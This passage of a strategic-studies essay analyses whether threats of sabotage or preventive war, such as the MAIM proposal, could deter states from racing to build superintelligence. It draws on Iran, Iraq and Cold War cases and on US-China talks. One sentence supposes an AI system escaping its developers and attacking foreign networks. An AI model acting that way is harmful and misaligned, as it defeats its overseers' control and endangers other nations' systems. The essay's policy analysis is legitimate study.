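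If the adversary always sees what the state is doing, there is no war. If the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from a preventive war, the state knows that arming would bring an attack and doesn't arm. If the shift is too small to justify a war, the threat isn't believable, and the state arms in peace as long as the weapons are worth their price. So a threat of preventive war deters arming only if the adversary is likely to detect the arming and the shift would be large relative to the losses from fighting.

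War becomes possible when a state can arm unseen. The state may hope to present its new weapons as a fait accompli, and its adversary, knowing this, may attack without good evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is arming. It would lose 100 if it were overtaken and 20 if it fought a preventive war that was sure to work, so it attacks whenever it puts the chance that its rival is arming above 20 percent. Its spies never raise false alarms, and they have found nothing. If they would have detected 90 percent of weapons programmes, the chance that the rival is arming falls to about 9 percent, and the government does not attack. If they would have detected only half, the chance is still 33 percent, so the government attacks, although in two out of three such cases the rival was not arming.

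Better weapons for preventive war make such mistakes more likely. If war would destroy the programme only half the time, the government would need to be 40 percent sure before attacking, and in the last case it would hold back. Debs and Monteiro show that, in general, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against others that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a cheap and reliable way to cripple a data centre would presumably tempt governments to sabotage AI projects on thin evidence.

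### After detection

Even a threatener that is very good at detecting attempts must decide how to respond to them. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when negotiators were preoccupied with how to catch cheating on arms agreements. He argued that a government tempted to cheat will also consider what would happen after it was caught. The injured side may disagree about what the evidence means, or its leaders may not want to tell voters that the agreement has failed and that they must now pay for more weapons.

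Germany announced in March 1935 that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. No one had to detect these violations, yet three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, well beyond the treaty's limits.

Suppose a threatener in the model detects 90 percent of attempts but acts on only one report in ten. It then punishes 9 percent of attempts, short of the 13 percent it needs. It would do better with spies who caught only a third of attempts and a government that acted on half of their reports, because it would then punish about 17 percent.

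### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to threaten attempts to build superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival racing for superintelligence would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each major power would hold back because it would know that the others could do this to it.

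MIRI describes an escalation ladder for the sabotage, which would start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Attacks on the project are deterrence by denial because they make the bid fail, while attacks on other targets are punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja make two separate claims about MAIM. They think states will be inclined to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They also think states should make this situation safer by agreeing on the ladder, discussing what would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections. They advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation, which is hard to reconcile with the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. They hope MAIM would last for some years,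 until states could move to an arrangement they could verify better.

The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the two and find that threats to sabotage AI lack much of what makes nuclear retaliation dependable. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and enough weapons survive to retaliate, but AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

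Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt a project when it saw an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. MAIM does escape the argument that success cancels the threat, because the saboteur acts before the rival has won.

They add that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim can't tell who was responsible. That seems right for a general fear of sabotage, but less so for particular acts. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software bug, they will fix the bug and start again without learning anything about a rival's resolve.

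### Where the line would be

MIRI's David Abecassis thinks the lack of clear red lines is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. The step from permitted use, such as writing software, to a decisive strategic advantage might be very short.

An earlier line has other difficulties. A company that tries to build a better programming assistant will probably also get a system that is better at AI research, so it is hard to ban one without banning the other. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training and added software. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. An earlier line is also vulnerable to salami tactics, because the speed-up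 that AI gives researchers grows smoothly and no particular month looks like the moment to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, the rival will learn from the first small acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

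The power grid is a weak comparison because a country would notice a blackout, even if it hadn't specified in advance how many cities would have to go dark, but it might not notice that a rival had automated its research. Ambiguity about the response may be useful to a threatener, but it still needs to recognise the event. Delaney's example of Russian flights near NATO territory is better. NATO countries can see on radar where a Russian aircraft is, but they don't say exactly what would make them shoot it down, and Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew they never would.

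This makes observation the more serious difficulty, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it is harder than those who proposed MAIM acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help a state that is trying to make the threat work.

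Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can detect the crossing, and for that it needs inspections. The state could instead threaten to attack things it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. This would amount to blackmail, and the state couldn't be sure that a rival that gave in under pressure was showing it everything.

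Hendrycks and Khoja would start with rough lines and ordinary espionage, and refine both through talks. This makes the problem less circular, because a government can threaten to act on strong suspicion without proof. But when governments have only suspicion, Debs and Monteiro expect attacks on states that have done nothing.

Inspections thorough enough to rule out a weapon would also expose the host country's military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, unlike nuclear technology, which occupies a narrow niche and has facilities that outsiders can observe. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. This would help inspectors identify weapons, but an attempt to build superintelligence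 could run entirely on civilian machines.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor factories and data centres more easily than software. But the world would then have to wait for some of the benefits of AI, and governments would have to threaten force over projects that are years away from endangering anyone.

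### If the bidder loses only its project

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that gives in to the threat stops its AI project, and a state that defies the threat has its project wrecked. The loss is essentially the same, so defiance has little downside.

To deter the rival, sabotage must stop more than 1 − c/(pV) of its bids, where c is the money and effort the rival has already spent when a bid is wrecked. It loses nothing by holding back. If pV is 50 and c is 10, sabotage must stop more than 80 percent of bids. If c is only 1, because the rival would have built most of the data centres anyway, the threshold rises to 98 percent.

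Sabotage probably could not be so reliable. MIRI points out that developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. A determined rival can also try again. If sabotage has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

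Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Sabotage could target the most dangerous methods, especially automated AI research, to push the state toward slower, safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it ignored every warning and moved its computers into bunkers, other governments would know it was determined to continue and could consider "sober next steps".

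In the model, if protection raises the cost of a bid from 10 to 20, sabotage needs to stop only 60 percent of bids to deter the rival. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If bunkers cut its success rate from 80 percent to 50, the bid is worth 5 to the rival even after paying for them. Deterrence would then depend on the "next steps", which presumably include force against targets beyond the project. As Abecassis observes, this turns MAIM from a strategy of denial into one of punishment, which is more dangerous.

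The objection is strongest when the bidder has nothing else at stake. In practice, a wrecked data centre would be one event in a wider crisis, and a government facing the threat might reasonably fear what came afterwards, but so might the government making the threat.

### The saboteur's own risk

A saboteur acts while it still has a great deal to lose, and it may have to attack a nuclear power that hasn't attacked it.

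Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would have the resolve. Training an AI system is normal and legal, unlike firing missiles at a data centre. A government would have to be very confident both that superintelligence brings dominance and that its rival was about to get it. Even then, the rival might deter the sabotage. They note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

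Hendrycks and Khoja think this underrates how security services work. Intelligence agencies spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, without needing a theory of superintelligence. Attitudes can also change. Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is convincing about preparation, but having a plan to disable a data centre is very different from ordering its use in peacetime, which is a decision for a president or a party leader.

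Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues is in effect a guide to deterring sabotage. A state can make its AI industry resilient enough that attacks look futile, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack. Mueller thinks the nuclear arsenals of the United States and China already do much to discourage large attacks, and crippling the sprawling American AI industry would take a large one. Small, deniable attacks are much harder to deter, but they also do less damage. Any sabotage strong enough to stop a bid may therefore be too dangerous to try.

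Retaliation in kind may not deter a losing state. If the losing state destroys the leader's data centres and loses its own in return, it has lost the less valuable set. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would need to threaten something worse, and that threat is harder to believe.

Some of the advice in this literature conflicts because it serves opposite aims. Mueller notes that putting likely targets near civilians can deter attacks by making them look more likely to escalate. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

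A government's decision to sabotage a foreign project can depend on how strong its evidence is that the project is a bid for superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the project is a bid, and that a bid would succeed half the time. If it counts being dominated as a loss of 300, its expected loss from doing nothing is 60. Sabotage would work half the time, which would reduce that loss by 30. But sabotage also carries a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 3,000, which adds an expected loss of 60, so the government does nothing. If it became certain that the project was a bid, its expected loss from doing nothing would rise to 150. Sabotage would then reduce that loss by 75, which is more than the 60 added by the risk of war, so the government would go ahead.

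A rival that understood this would keep its project ambiguous for as long as it could. Good evidence tends to come late, so the threatener may have little time left to act if it waits for proof that the rival's AI is improving itself.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similarly divided view. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over a feared shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's leading systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

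In 1962 Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missile sites, which he could show to allies and the United Nations. A government that wanted to stop an attempt to build superintelligence might have only weaker evidence, such as an intercepted memo and electricity bills. But the missiles in Cuba would not have given the Soviet Union dominance over the United States, and Kennedy still risked war. If leaders came to believe that far more was at stake, they might act on much poorer evidence.

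William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how, in 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. Moscow showed no interest, and the Americans decided against attacking alone, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

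### Delaney's estimates

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this argument, with the United States as the leading state and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

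He sees good arguments on both sides of each estimate. Chinese spies would probably follow American progress closely, but many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. China would have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint, yet it might prefer to copy or steal the leading systems and stay close behind. American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about global dominance, but backing down might look weak.

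These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them matter. Raising each by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. Multiplying the estimates also doesn't capture how they affect each other. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

His figures also imply, though he doesn't say so, a substantial risk of escalation. If there is a 42 percent chance that China would fear domination and attack effectively, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then refuse to back down, the chance of both is about 17 percent. So for every three cases in which sabotage leads to restraint, there are two in which China has attacked and the United States presses on. Some of those two would end in a limited conflict or none, but the ratio is alarming for a policy meant to keep the peace.

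Much of the 25 percent also reflects compellence rather than deterrence in the strict sense, because Delaney counts cases in which China attacks and the United States then gives way. A fully successful threat would keep the United States from racing at all. Delaney acknowledges that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best course might be not to race, at least not visibly.

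### Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. That effort is the best recent test of a threat against an attempt, and the threateners had nearly every advantage.

For about twenty years, the United States and Israel had said they would not allow Iran to build a nuclear weapon. Iran apparently took this seriously enough not to build one. American intelligence agencies judged that it had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, and they told Congress in March 2025 that it had not restarted it. But Iran kept getting closer to being able to build a weapon. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

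The attackers knew a lot about the programme. Agency inspectors visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured the stockpile, and Israeli spies had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Even so, the evidence about Iran's intentions was in dispute when Israel attacked on June 13. Israeli leaders said Iran had secretly begun to move towards a weapon, and American intelligence agencies had recently said that it hadn't. No government is likely to know as much about a rival's AI laboratories as the attackers knew about Iran's programme.

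On June 22 the United States joined in, dropping 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Submarine-launched missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. The strikes severely damaged the plants. A preliminary American intelligence report estimated that they had set the programme back by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

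After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and for months the agency could not verify where the enriched uranium was. The attack was meant to stop the programme, and it destroyed much of the machinery. But it also destroyed much of what outsiders knew about the programme, which any later threat would depend on. Something similar had happened in Iraq after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and secret weapons programme.

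The strikes didn't settle the dispute either. Eight months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, though by then they also wanted to topple the regime. A state that relies on stopping attempts may have to keep stopping them for as long as its rival wants to try.

Still, two governments did carry out the threat. They attacked Iran's nuclear programme on contested evidence, before it had produced a weapon, and accepted the risk of retaliation. Anyone who thinks that states never act on such threats has to explain this. The obvious explanation is that Iran had no nuclear weapons and that Israel had already weakened Iran's main ally, Hezbollah. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held off, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. If conventional artillery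 could make the United States hesitate, Chinese or American nuclear missiles should make an attacker hesitate too.

Secrecy can help an attacker avoid retaliation. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert and said nothing about it publicly until 2018. Syria denied that there had been a reactor, so it had no need to retaliate. Covert sabotage of an AI project might let the victim save face in the same way, which is probably the best argument for the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. This works best when the victim would rather not admit what it was building, but an American AI company with shareholders and insurers might find it difficult to stay silent.

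### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A threat against the attempt works better if both sides know what counts as an attempt, and governments can discuss that. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement a day later used a blander name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the American use of the term.

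By early October, the two governments had agreed to talk. The reported terms provided for a channel and a further meeting, but not for limits on AI research or inspections of data centres. The difference over the name may be diplomatic fussiness, but it could also mean that China doesn't yet accept that superintelligence is a separate thing that needs its own rules. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the US government believed that the winner of the race would rule the world.

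The incident channel might be useful sooner than the dialogue. If an AI system escaped its developers and began attacking foreign networks, the government responsible could warn the other that this was an accident. If a training run failed for no clear reason, the victim could ask the other government whether it had sabotaged the run. A denial wouldn't be very convincing, since a saboteur would also deny it, but a prompt offer to share technical records might be more convincing.

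The dialogue could also let each side explain which developments it would find intolerable, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They expect the fear of sabotage to push states towards inspections, because a government that won't trust others to keep to a voluntary limit might accept one it could check and enforce. To reassure a nervous rival, Mueller advises the state that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of its AI. A government that tells its voters that whoever wins the race will dominate the world also gives the other side's generals a possible reason to stop it.
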